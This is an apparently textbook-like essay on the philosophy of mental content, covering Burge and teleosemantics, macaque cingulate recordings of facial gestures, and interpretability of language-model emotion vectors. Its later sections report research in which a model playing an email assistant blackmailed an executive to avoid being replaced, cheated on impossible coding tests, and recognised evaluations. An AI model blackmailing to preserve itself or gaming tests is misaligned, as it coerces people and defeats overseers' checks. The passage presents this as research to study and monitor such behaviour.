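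The patient's reaction counts against the idea that he meant a wider ailment all along. If he had, he could have told the doctor that they were using the word differently. Instead he concluded that he had been wrong about his thigh. People sometimes accept someone else's use of a word to avoid an argument, but he seems to have been trying to talk about the same illness as his doctor.

If our surroundings help to fix our thoughts, we might not know what we are thinking. The woman on Earth can't tell by introspection whether she is thinking of water or twater. Davidson replies that if we asked her what she believed, she would correctly answer "that there's a glass of water here". Her double would also be right to say this, because the same words mean something else on Twin Earth.

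### What the two patients share

An internalist can accept everything in the table and still say that the two patients share *narrow content*, which is content that internal duplicates must share whatever their surroundings. For example, both patients might think "I have the illness that people here call 'arthritis' in my thigh". This thought is false in one community and true in the other, just as "It's raining here" can be false in one town and true in the next. But people can think about water without thinking about words, so a more general suggestion is that a narrow content is a rule that gives the thought's truth condition in each setting.

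Narrow content is useful for explaining behaviour. Both patients rub their thighs, worry and make an appointment, and the difference in how their neighbours talk does not affect any of this. For this reason, Jerry Fodor argued that psychology should deal only with states inside the person.

But the rule can't be true or false until we specify the setting, so it doesn't explain error by itself. Internalists also risk making their view true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if narrow content just means whatever comes closest to content among a person's internal properties, Swampman trivially has it. Internalists still have to explain why the rule picks out illnesses rather than, say, musical notes with the same pattern of relations, which was Newman's problem. A teleosemanticist can accept narrow content as an addition to the theory, but it isn't yet a replacement.

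### Words with ancestors

Natural selection shaped both patients' brains in the same way, so a theory based only on genes couldn't explain the difference between them. But on Millikan's theory, words have functions too. People learned "arthritis" from earlier speakers and kept using it because it helped them discuss, and perhaps treat, inflamed joints. The patient's use copies those earlier uses, so it keeps their function even when he applies the word to his thigh. In the imagined community, the same sound descends from different earlier uses and has a different function, like the same bark in the northern and southern vervets.

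The patient's *belief* may have no earlier copies, so its function must be *derived*, or inherited from the mechanism that produces it. A cuttlefish, for example, has a mechanism for matching its skin to the surface it rests on. On a chessboard, it may produce a pattern that no cuttlefish has shown before, yet the pattern has the function of matching the chessboard. That function comes from the mechanism's general job together with the particular surface.

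Similarly, suppose the function of our word-learning mechanisms is to produce inner states that match whatever the words are for. The patient's "arthritis" state then has the derived function of matching inflamed joints in the actual community, and a wider range of ailments in the imagined one. This gives Burge's result without any difference inside the two men. It also explains why Swampman's talk is a harder case, since he hasn't copied his words from anyone.

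Demski reaches a similar view by a different route. If he says "wire" when he means a hose, *he* means a hose, but the word still doesn't mean hose, because a whole society works to keep its meaning stable. That work also explains how lies can have meaning even though a liar isn't trying to match the facts. The distinction between what a speaker means and what his words mean suggests a way to reconcile Davidson and Burge. The patient may privately associate "arthritis" with a vague ailment of the joints and limbs, while the word he utters means inflammation of the joints. Davidson and Burge would still disagree about whether the private association or the word's meaning fixes his belief.

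On Millikan's account, then, social context is largely a kind of selection history, though the history belongs to a word and not to a species or an individual. Burge's case doesn't show whether the community's *present* habits matter as well, because in each of his communities past and present usage agree. The two differed in August 2006, when astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. A sailor who hadn't heard the news might have said the next day that Pluto was a planet. Everyone she had learned the word from had counted Pluto as one. If the word's history fixes its meaning, she was right, and the meaning could change only as people copied the new usage. If the experts of the day fix it, she was wrong, because the vote had already changed the meaning.

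Many of us intend words like "planet" and "arthritis" to mean whatever the experts mean by them, as Burge's patient seems to. Deferring to experts is a practice that people copy, and it has presumably lasted because it helps them, for instance when they need treatment. So a teleosemanticist doesn't have to treat deference as a separate social factor, even though experts can change their minds overnight and selection can't work that fast. She can accept that the vote changed what the sailor's word meant, and explain the change by people's long-standing practice of leaving such questions to astronomers.

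## Facial gestures in the monkey brain: what neural recordings can and cannot show

Unlike Swampman's internal structure, which philosophers can stipulate, a real animal's has to be observed. In January 2026 Geena Ianni, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues published a study in *Science* in which they recorded neurons in several parts of the cortex while macaques moved their faces. The study gives the closest view yet of the brain activity behind facial signals, so it is a good case for examining how much neural recordings reveal about content.

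### Four areas and three gestures

Neurologists had long thought that emotional and voluntary facial movements come from different parts of the brain. *The amygdalo-motor pathways and the control of facial expressions* (Gothard, 2014) describes their main evidence, which came from stroke patients. Patients with damage to the motor and premotor cortex, on the side of the brain, can't smile symmetrically when asked to, but they smile normally at a joke. Those with damage to the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, can move their faces on request but don't show emotion spontaneously.

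Ianni's team expected to find a similar division in macaques. They used brain scans to find the areas that move the face, then placed electrodes in the primary motor cortex, the ventral premotor cortex, the cingulate motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Rockefeller University's *How the brain creates facial expressions* describes the three gestures they studied. A threatening macaque stares straight ahead with its jaw open and teeth bared. In a lipsmack, it rapidly puckers its lips and flattens its ears. The third gesture was chewing, which is voluntary but not social.

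The Transmitter's *Some facial expressions are less reflexive than previously thought* reports that the study used two macaques. It also calls the threat face a grimace, a term that usually refers to the silent bared-teeth display, which is a different expression and was not one of the three gestures studied.

Vázquez, Ianni and colleagues (2025) analysed the same data in *Neural Synchrony Links Sensorimotor Cortices in a Network for Facial Motor Control* and described how they got the monkeys to make faces. The monkeys sat with their heads fixed for blocks of seven to ten minutes. In some blocks an experimenter fed them pieces of fruit. In others they watched videos of monkeys, faced a live monkey or a human, or looked at a cartoon-like monkey whose face copied the movements of an experimenter in another room.

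All four areas were active during all three gestures. Each had a similar mix of neurons that fired for any gesture and neurons that fired for a particular one. But the overall pattern of firing differed between gestures, so researchers could train a *decoder*, a statistical procedure that predicts the gesture from the activity.

### Stable and changing codes

The areas differed mainly in how their activity changed over time. Suppose a researcher records two neurons in the cingulate cortex and two in the motor cortex. This table gives invented firing rates for the four neurons, in spikes per second.

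| | Before a threat | Before a lipsmack | During a threat | During a lipsmack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cingulate neurons | 12 and 4 | 4 and 12 | 12 and 4 | 4 and 12 |
| Motor neurons | 12 and 4 | 4 and 12 | 3 and 9 | 9 and 3 |

A decoder trained on the activity before the movement would learn to predict a threat whenever the first neuron fires more than the second. This rule still works for the cingulate pair once the face is moving, so that pair has a *stable* code. The motor pair has a *dynamic* code, because the same rule now gets every gesture wrong, even though the activity still distinguishes the gestures and a new rule would work perfectly.

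The real recordings showed the same contrast. Cingulate activity stayed stable before and throughout a gesture, while activity in the motor and somatosensory cortex changed quickly as the movement began. Premotor activity was in between. Ianni explains in *Macaque facial gestures are more than just a reflex, study finds* (Krywko, 2026) that a single decoder could read the expression from the cingulate cortex at any point. According to William Haseltine's *How the Brain Interprets Faces Into Social Messages*, the most stable signals predicted the gesture almost a second before the face moved.

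Neural activity before a facial movement doesn't show that the movement is voluntary. A sneeze also builds up before the face moves, but it is involuntary. Scientific American's *Do monkeys make faces on purpose?* reports that Bridget Waller and Jamie Whitehouse think expressions may be partly voluntary "tools for social influence". Nautilus' *Why Is That Monkey Giving Me a Dirty Look?* (2026) goes further and describes readers' own giddy smiles as voluntary decisions.

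The overlap with chewing is also weak evidence. Sebastian Korb, a psychologist not involved in the study, points out that people with damage to the lateral cortex often have one side of the face paralysed but can typically still smile with both sides. So the areas probably do somewhat different jobs, even if each contains information about every gesture.

### Does the stable code carry a social purpose?

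The team thinks that the cingulate cortex handles the social purpose and context of a gesture, while the areas with dynamic codes drive the muscles. This would explain the difference in timing, because a monkey's desire to chase off a rival lasts as long as the threat does, but the commands to its lips have to change from moment to moment. The anatomy also fits. Gothard notes that the cingulate face area exchanges signals with the amygdala, which evaluates other animals' faces, and sends signals to the part of the brainstem that contains centres that control bodily arousal.

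However, many things stay the same for a second or two. The monkey may be aroused throughout, have a rival in view, or expect a reward. It may also be planning to make a certain face without representing what the face is for. Any of these could produce a stable code. Freiwald himself suggests that neurons active before the movement may represent the animal's internal state, which is not obviously the same as its purpose.

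Chewing has no social purpose, yet activity in the cingulate cortex differed between chewing and the other gestures, so the code can't be exclusively social. It may represent purposes in general, including eating, or the activity might just reflect the presence of food, since the monkeys chewed in blocks when someone was feeding them.

Food doesn't explain the difference between threats and lipsmacks, but those gestures differ in both purpose and muscle movements, so a test of purpose needs the same gesture made for different purposes. Lipsmacks would be suitable, because macaques use them to signal either receptivity or submission. When a macaque makes the same lip movements to submit to a dominant male and to welcome a friend, the stable code should differ if it carries purpose, but not if it carries only a plan to lipsmack.

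Recordings of the bared-teeth display in fights and in peaceful encounters could likewise help to answer Flack and de Waal's question about submission and subordination, but the monkeys' heads could not be fixed. Alan Fridlund, whose view of expressions the new study might seem to support, doubts that staged laboratory interactions fully capture primate communication. His worry seems fair for a study of social purpose, since a monkey that can't approach or leave can pursue few social purposes.

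### Monkeys facing monkeys

An earlier experiment did vary the social context while keeping other things nearly the same. Shepherd and Freiwald (2018), in *Functional Networks for Social Communication in the Macaque Monkey*, scanned ten monkeys while they watched videos of other monkeys making faces. The researchers had filmed the same facial movements from the front and from both sides, so the filmed monkey seemed to be looking either at the viewer or at somebody else.

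The viewers lipsmacked in only 225 of the 16,224 two-second segments the researchers scored. The monkey on the screen was facing them in 185 of these, and another 25 came during the blank screen just afterwards. The other conditions together accounted for 15. So the monkeys hardly ever lipsmacked unless another monkey seemed to be looking at them.

A group of areas near the front of the cingulate cortex was about twice as active when the filmed monkey faced the viewer. The cingulate motor area, which moves the face, was just behind this group. Shepherd and Freiwald found that the areas for seeing faces, for social context and for moving the face were largely separate. If they are right, a researcher looking for a representation of the social situation might do better to record a few millimetres in front of the cingulate motor area than inside it.

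Activity in this front region might represent "someone is facing me", which was false every time because the monkeys in the videos were not looking at anyone in the scanner. Or it might represent only "a face seen from the front", which was always true. The scans fit both readings equally well. The teleosemantic argument for the first reading is that responding to a face seen from the front would have helped earlier monkeys because a real monkey was usually looking at them. A theory based only on what sets off the activity gives no reason to prefer that reading.

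*Self-monitoring of social facial expressions in the primate amygdala and cingulate cortex* (2012) describes neural recordings from pairs of live monkeys that sat facing each other with a shutter between them. When the shutter opened briefly, the monkeys often made faces at each other. Single neurons in the amygdala and cingulate cortex fired in time with particular gestures, some before the monkey's own face moved and others afterwards.

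According to Gothard, a later comparison with recordings from the facial muscles found that amygdala neurons respond mainly after the muscles have started to move. They may be responding to the feeling of the face moving. Activity that comes after a gesture can't have caused it, but a decoder could use that activity to identify the gesture just as well. So we can't tell from successful decoding whether an area is controlling the face or monitoring it.

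### From predicting a threat to representing one

Suppose that a certain pattern of cingulate activity comes before every threat face, and that a decoder trained on it is almost always right. Someone might conclude that the pattern represents a threat. But "represents a threat" could mean several things, and these come apart in cases like the following:

- In the first case, a monkey is ready to attack and threatens a visitor that has come in peace.
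- In the second, a real challenger appears, but it leaves before the monkey's face has moved. The monkey was ready to attack.
- In the third, a frightened monkey threatens a real challenger but isn't ready to attack.

Assume that the same cingulate pattern occurs in all of them.

| What the pattern might mean | Peaceful visitor | Challenger that leaves | Frightened monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That monkey is challenging me" | False | True | True |
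| "I am about to make a threat face" | True | False | True |
| "I am ready to attack" | True | True | False |
| "Make a threat face" | Obeyed | Not obeyed | Obeyed |

The decoder's success rate doesn't help us choose between the rows. The researchers trained it to predict faces, so they would count the case of the challenger that leaves as its only failure. If they had trained it to predict what the other monkey was doing, its only failure would have been the case of the peaceful visitor. The label the researchers chose determines what counts as a mistake by the decoder, so we still don't know whether the monkey's brain made one.

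In *Use and usability*, Baker and colleagues give another example to show why information alone doesn't provide a standard of error. Someone who puts on glasses with prisms that flip the image will at first reach to the left for a cup on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system has misrepresented where the cup is. But her brain states carry as much information about the locations of things as anyone else's. An observer who knew about the prisms could work out from her brain activity exactly where the cup was.

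### Four criteria applied to the cingulate cortex

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, propose four criteria for representation. Besides correlating with what it represents, neural activity must help to cause behaviour. The behaviour it makes possible should fail when the activity is absent. The activity also needs a function that determines which cases are misrepresentations.

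The *Science* study provides the correlation, but the evidence for the second criterion is less direct. Vázquez and colleagues passed small currents into the cingulate cortex of one monkey and recorded electrical responses in the other three areas. They did this while the monkey was sitting quietly, to find out how the areas are connected, so the result doesn't show that cingulate activity changes what the face does. They also found that cingulate activity helped to predict later activity in the primary motor cortex, more so during threats than during lipsmacks. We would expect this if the cingulate cortex influences the motor cortex, but a third area could be driving both.

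An experiment on vision, reported in 1990 by Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome, shows what stronger evidence would look like. Monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. When the researchers stimulated groups of neurons that normally respond to one direction of motion, the monkeys became more likely to choose that direction. The equivalent here would be to replace the cingulate pattern for a threat with the pattern for a lipsmack. If the monkey then lipsmacked at a rival it would otherwise have threatened, we would have good reason to think later stages use the pattern. Michael Platt, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the *Science* study, makes a similar point when he distinguishes what an area does from "what information is available there".

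The stroke patients provide some evidence on the third criterion, because people with cingulate damage stop showing emotion spontaneously. But a stroke destroys tissue rather than removing one pattern of activity and leaving the others. Gothard describes patients with damage to this region who hardly moved or spoke. After they recovered, they remembered people asking them questions and said they had felt no desire to respond. This fits the idea that the cingulate cortex deals with the purpose of an expression, but it also fits the idea that the damage removes the motivation to do much at all.

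The third criterion may be too strict. All four areas have information about the gesture, so if researchers silenced the cingulate pattern, another area might take over and the monkey might threaten as usual. It would be odd to conclude that the cingulate pattern had never represented anything. A plane with two altimeters can land safely if one breaks, even though both were measuring its height. The activity should only need to make a difference in normal conditions.

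Function is the hardest of the four to establish by recording. Baker and colleagues give the example of animals that flee from a dark shape looming towards them. The neural activity matches the looming pattern of light, but many researchers assume that the animal represents something dangerous, because a pattern of light alone gives it no reason to flee. The toad raised the same problem, and so does the cingulate pattern. On Millikan's theory, we would ask what conditions the areas that use the pattern depended on in the past. Threatening another monkey presumably helped when that monkey would back down, so the pattern might both direct the face to threaten and describe the other monkey as likely to give way. On Neander's theory, we would ask what the cingulate cortex has the function of responding to. We can learn much less about that from the study, because the researchers sorted the activity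 by the gesture that followed and not by what the monkey had seen.

An internalist can explain the pattern's content fairly well if the pattern is read as a command. If it normally makes the jaw open and the lips draw back, its content might be "open the jaw and draw back the lips", and we could discover this without knowing anything about the monkey's ancestors or companions. If the pattern produced a lipsmack instead, the command would not have been carried out. But this content covers only the movement. The movement is a *threat* because of its effect on other monkeys, now or in the past, and no recording from the sender's motor system includes that effect. The internalist would have to find another state in the monkey's brain that represents the rival backing down, and then explain what gives that state its content.

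### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Functions can come from learning as well as natural selection, and two experiments on face perception show how hard it is to separate these sources. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported raising infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces. Their human carers wore masks. When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they preferred them to pictures of other things and could distinguish individual faces of both humans and monkeys. Sugita then let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. Afterwards it was good at distinguishing faces of the kind it had seen but had great difficulty with the other kind.

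This suggests that monkeys inherit some ability to process faces, which experience then narrows. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and then scanned their brains. Normal macaques have *face patches*, areas of the visual cortex that respond much more to faces than to other objects. But the deprived monkeys had none, though they had patches for other categories and a normal basic map of the visual field in their cortex. They also didn't look preferentially at faces, which conflicts with Sugita's result. Both experiments used few animals, and differences in rearing or in the pictures might explain the conflict.

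Arcaro and colleagues suggest that a newborn monkey has a map of the visual field but no template for faces. Because it looks directly at faces so much, the parts of the cortex that handle the centre of its gaze come to specialise in them. This could explain why face patches appear in the same places in different monkeys, even if there is no gene for recognising faces. It might also partly explain why Miller's isolates could not read faces, although nobody scanned their brains.

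A piece of cortex that would have become a face patch might come to respond to hands instead, because the monkey saw its carers' hands every day. If selection gave that cortex the function of responding to faces, it is malfunctioning. If selection favoured cortex that specialises in whatever an infant looks at most, it is working properly, and represents hands as well as a normal face patch represents faces. Arcaro and colleagues' explanation favours the second view, in which learning would largely determine what the patch represents. Sugita's result is easier to reconcile with an inherited function.

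Neither experiment counts against internalism, for the same reason that the isolation experiments didn't: the deprived monkeys' brains were different too.

### Is content the investigator's gloss?

Egan would say that we have expected too much of the recordings. In her view, a computational theory of a brain area describes the mathematical function the area computes, and that function is a real part of the explanation. Describing the area's states as being about prey, edges or threats is a *gloss* that investigators add to connect the computation with the ability they wanted to explain, such as catching food or dealing with rivals. Which gloss they choose depends partly on their interests.

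Egan's view fits what the scientists have said about the cingulate cortex surprisingly well. Some describe its activity in terms of social purpose and others in terms of an internal state or the context, but they agree about the firing patterns. Egan can say that each description is useful for explaining something and that there is no further fact about which one gives the true content.

But some of these descriptions lead to different predictions. An angry monkey with nobody to threaten has the internal state but no social purpose, so an experiment could favour one description over the other. Egan can accept this, because the experiment would test what the activity correlates with and what it causes. Error is a more serious problem. Monkeys threatened harmless visitors long before there were any neuroscientists, and some of them seem to have been wrong about the visitors at the time. Egan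 could reply that the wasted threats were real, and that only the description of a brain state as "false" is ours. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why this gloss is so much better than one on which the monkey correctly represented the visitor as a visitor. If the explanation is that the state guides threats, and that threats help only against challengers, then the facts that make the gloss good look very much like the facts that teleosemanticists think fix content.

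Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini take nearly the opposite view in *Neural Representations Observed* (2018). They argue that neuroscientists now routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, rather than only positing them to explain behaviour, and that neural representations are therefore as real as neurons.

The experiment with moving dots makes this claim attractive. When researchers activated the neurons that respond to upward motion, the monkey chose "up" more often. It would be strange to call a state with such a systematic role in the monkey's judgements merely a convenient description. The cingulate recordings are weaker evidence so far, because nobody has changed the activity to see whether the gesture changes with it.

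But even for the dots, it is less clear that anyone has observed the content. The neurons might represent upward motion in the world or upward motion across the retina, and these always occur together when the monkey keeps its eyes still. Thomson and Piccinini could answer that better experiments can separate the two, for instance by letting the eyes move. They could add that physiologists observe hearts pumping blood without first settling what makes pumping a heart's function. Someone who watches a heart on a screen is watching a pump, but Millikan and Cummins would still disagree about whether the heart's ancestors are part of what makes it one.

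## Language models: reading content from a trained network

Researchers who study a language model can read every number inside it, change any of them and run the same text again. Neuroscientists who record from a monkey's cortex see only a small sample of its neurons, and they can't repeat a moment with one thing changed. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, points out that all of a model's components are open to inspection, but how they work together is still unclear. Researchers also have to work out what the numbers represent.

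A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these numbers through many layers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's *activations*. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that seems to go with something in particular, such as horses or anger. The feature is a vehicle, and the label researchers give it is a claim about its content.

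### Finding "desperate"

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

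Suppose a layer has only two activations. If they average 6 and 2 in the desperate stories, and 3 and 3 across all the stories, the "desperate" vector is the difference, (3, −1). To measure how active the vector is in a new text, we multiply each of the text's activations by the matching number in the vector and add the results. A text with activations (5, 2) scores 5 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 13, and one with activations (2, 4) scores 2.

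The labels were then tested on a large collection of other documents, where the vectors were most active in passages that expressed the matching emotion. The "desperate" vector also raised the probability of tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

The team then changed the activations, a technique called *steering*. In the simplified example, adding half the "desperate" vector to (2, 4) gives (3.5, 3.5), and the score rises from 2 to 7. The team steered the model in a test where it played a company's email assistant. The assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the model used blackmail when the team added or subtracted a vector scaled to 5% of the activations' typical size.

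| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The blackmail test used an early version of the model, because the final version recognised such tests too often to blackmail anyone. In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass tests that were impossible to pass. It cheated in about 5% of attempts when steered strongly away from "desperate", and in about 70% when steered equally strongly towards it.

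Other researchers find the features first and label them afterwards. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to break activations into thousands of simpler features. The researchers picked out the features that were prominent for each emotion and used combinations of them to steer a model.

### What makes the label right?

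The steering results show that the model uses the "desperate" vector, evidence of a kind that was missing for the monkeys' cingulate cortex. But they don't show what the vector represents. It might mean that the speaker is desperate or that desperate words are coming, or it might be an instruction to act as a desperate person would.

In the study, steering the model towards "desperate" in the coding test made it cheat more, but its writing showed no clear signs of emotion. So the vector does more than prepare emotional wording. It is active when desperation matters to the current or coming phrase, not for as long as a character is desperate. The same emotion vectors respond to the user, to characters in stories and to the assistant. "Claude is desperate" would therefore be a bad label for the vector, whether or not a model can feel anything, which the study doesn't address.

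One result closely resembles the farmer's cow at night. A user writes that they feel great because they have taken Tylenol and their pain is gone. The "terrified" vector is more active in the later layers when the dose is 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when it is 1,000. The user isn't terrified and doesn't sound it. If the vector means "the speaker is terrified", the higher activity is a mistake. Sofroniew and colleagues instead take the vector to reflect the model's assessment of the situation, and on that reading the higher activity is correct. The difference was also marked just before the model's reply, where concern would be appropriate, which gives their reading some independent support. But the activations alone don't show that the first reading is wrong.

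The researchers also trained a decoder to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including emotions the character was hiding. It identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training examples, so they didn't accept it as a representation of hidden emotion.

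### Training in place of natural selection

A teleosemanticist would ask how the vector came to be there. In the main stage of training, called *pre-training*, the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. Its error, or *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. The loss is 2 bits at a probability of ¼ and 1 bit at ½. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how it computes its activations, to lower the loss.

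Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, propose that training is a form of selection, and that the function of an arrangement of weights is what it did to lower the loss, much as a heart's function is to pump blood. If some weights detect desperation, and training kept them because this helped to predict what desperate characters write next, then detecting desperation is their function, and the model can misrepresent because they can fail at it.

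Training adjusts a single network, whereas natural selection selects among the members of a population. Training is more like learning, which most teleosemanticists also accept as a source of functions. Nobody designed the "desperate" vector, although engineers designed the training algorithm, so the vector's function doesn't simply come from their intentions.

It is harder to say which parts of the network have functions of their own. A commenter on a post about this problem imagines a component that responds to horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas. A network could recognise objects perfectly with such components if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Training favours whatever improves the output of the whole network, so we may have no word for a component's function. This doesn't rule out components having functions, since evolution also works on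 whole animals and their hearts still have functions.

### The world or the text?

If training gives a component its function, that function might be only to predict text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but few people have heard. A model that hasn't been retrained still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw". Pre-training rewards the probable word whether or not the resulting sentence is true, so on Williams's account a model with no other training has made no mistake.

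In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) adds the case of a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no word refers to anything. The model would probably become good at predicting the next word, even though the text had no connection with the world.

Learning to predict text is therefore not enough for content about the world, but a model might still track the world as a means of predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. A decoder could identify from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. The model therefore seems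 to predict moves by keeping track of the board. If so, a part of Othello-GPT can have the function of tracking the board while the whole model has the function of predicting moves, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood, which helps the whole animal survive.

Othello is an easy case because its rules work rather like a grammar for lists of moves. With real places, patterns in text can differ from the facts. Researchers have found that activations for place names match the places' locations, but such structural correspondences are easy to find, and the activations might match only the way people write about places. Following Shea, Williams asks which match explains the model's success, and proposes an experiment to find out. For example, texts may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to fit the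 real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and then adjust them to fit the most common pairs of words. If the model relies on a representation of real capitals, the first adjustment should improve its performance more.

For a model with only pre-training, "performance" here has to mean predicting probable words, not giving true answers. Such a model could still use facts to make its predictions. For example, it might start from the real capital and then change its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography.

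A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Williams discusses, comes close to this test. They pushed a model's activations for a city away from the values that matched its real coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the country the city was in. But they scored the answers for truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text. They also didn't test the rival match, between the activations and patterns of words. The result makes it more likely that the models use a map of the world, but it can't rule out that they use a map of the text instead.

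The "desperate" vector is a harder case than the map, because much of the desperation in the training text is fictional. When a character in a novel is desperate, the vector helps to predict the next sentence even though no real person need be desperate. In all the successful predictions, the text continues as a desperate person's words or actions would. On Millikan's theory, that pattern in the text would be the best candidate for the vector's content after pre-training, so the content would be about people only indirectly.

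### What human feedback adds

Most chatbots go through further training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards answers that this network scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that this can give a model functions that concern the world. If raters prefer true answers, the model has the weights it does partly because earlier answers were true. Williams agrees. After such training, the model that answers "Warsaw" when the capital is Kraków has made a mistake, even if most people would give the same answer.

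Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a model's internal states need a causal link to what they are about, and that text can provide one. We can think about Aristotle although we know of him only through texts. They conclude that a model doesn't need a body or a camera to represent the world, and that training on images wouldn't be enough by itself. They suggest two other possible sources of standards beyond prediction: examples of a task in the user's prompt, and the rules of games that a model learned from its training text.

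Grindrod objects that feedback is a fairly marginal part of training. GPT-3 was already impressive without it, so it would be odd if feedback determined whether a model has content. But a short lesson can change what a skill is for, even if the skill took years to acquire. Feedback could likewise matter for content even if it contributes less to performance than the rest of training.

A more serious difficulty is that raters reward answers they *believe* are true. A rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will prefer "Sydney". Feedback might therefore give the model the function of telling the truth or only that of satisfying raters. The frog's flies and specks raise the same problem, since the answers that training reinforced were usually both true and satisfying to raters. A defender can reply that raters' approval depended on the truth more often than on any particular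 error, but that doesn't clearly rule out that the function is to give answers a rater would accept.

Feedback also produces a more realistic pair of duplicates than Davidson and Swampman. Suppose that raters like all of a model's answers equally, so the algorithm leaves its weights unchanged. The model now has a history of people checking its answers for truth. If that history helps to keep the model as it is, its states might gain new content under a theory like Shea's. An internalist will reasonably find it strange that content could change when the weights have not.

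Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after its later training, which made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "exuberant" less so. They assumed that each vector kept its meaning. Their evidence that the representations were stable supports this assumption if structure fixes content. But if training history fixes content, a vector's meaning could change while its direction stayed the same, for example if it went from predicting characters' behaviour to guiding the assistant's.

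### Words from a community

Grindrod thinks we should look for meaning in the model's words instead of its internal states. English speakers gave "Birmingham" its meaning before language models existed, and a model that uses the word can inherit that meaning, much as Burge's patient inherits the meaning of "arthritis". Grindrod applies Millikan's theory that words have functions because speakers copy them, and Gareth Evans's account of names. For Evans, some people keep a name attached to its bearer through their dealings with the bearer, and others pick up the name from them. Grindrod thinks a model can use a name it has picked up from others, but can't help keep the name attached to its bearer.

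Parrots also copy words, so copying alone can't be enough to give words meaning. Grindrod accepts that a model's inner workings matter, and cites evidence that models encode grammatical roles and track which words refer to the same thing. This makes models much more like ordinary speakers than parrots are, though it doesn't establish exactly what a system needs beyond copying.

On this view, "Warsaw" is a false answer once the capital has moved, even if the model has only learned to predict text. That seems right about the sentence, but it doesn't follow that anything inside the model was false. The "desperate" vector isn't a word that anyone has copied. The community explains why the word "desperate" means what it does in English, but researchers still have to show that it is the right word for the vector.

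### A horse feature and a cow

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between a philosopher and an AI alignment researcher, applies the disjunction problem to research on the insides of neural networks. If a network's horse feature fires at a picture of a cow at night, a researcher who labels features by what activates them may conclude that the feature has several unrelated meanings, when the network has mistaken the cow for a horse. The dialogue suggests looking at what training optimised the feature to do, as well as what it does now.

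One commenter replies that we only need to look at the network's predictions. If the network then predicts brown fur and black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" is a good label. If it confidently predicts a horse and the light reveals a cow, the network was wrong. Another commenter points out that the error may lie in the researcher's tool, because a sparse autoencoder can produce a feature that fires when the network's own detector does not. Later layers may also correct an early error. Testing these possibilities requires different kinds of evidence.

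| What researchers find when the feature fires at the cow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The network goes on to predict a horse's mane and tail | The network is wrong |
| It treats horses and dark cows alike and predicts both equally well | The label is too narrow |
| Later layers cancel the feature's effect, and the network describes a cow | One part erred, and another corrected it |
| Changing the feature makes no difference to the network | The tool has found something the network doesn't use |

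The table is a sensible guide to research, but we still need a theory of content. To say that the network predicts a *horse's* mane, we already have to know what its prediction is about. The one clear standard for a language model's predictions is the next token. If a farmer mistakes the cow in his field for a horse and writes a page about it, an active horse feature will help the model predict the page. The model is then right about the text, but we can't tell from its predictions alone whether it has misrepresented the animal.

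Some commenters think researchers don't need to know what fixes a feature's content. They treat "this feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge" as shorthand for what will happen if someone removes or amplifies the feature. The alignment researcher in the dialogue says a similar comment is close to his own view. This is enough for many purposes. For example, anyone who wants to prevent blackmail can monitor the "desperate" vector without settling what it represents.

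But a label is useful partly because it suggests what will happen in untested cases, and it can mislead. In Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, slight steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, as we might expect, but strong steering reduced it, because the assistant exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with. "Angry" still looks like a good label, but only because we know how angry people behave. Someone with only the earlier steering results might have predicted more blackmail.

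### Do existing theories cover language models?

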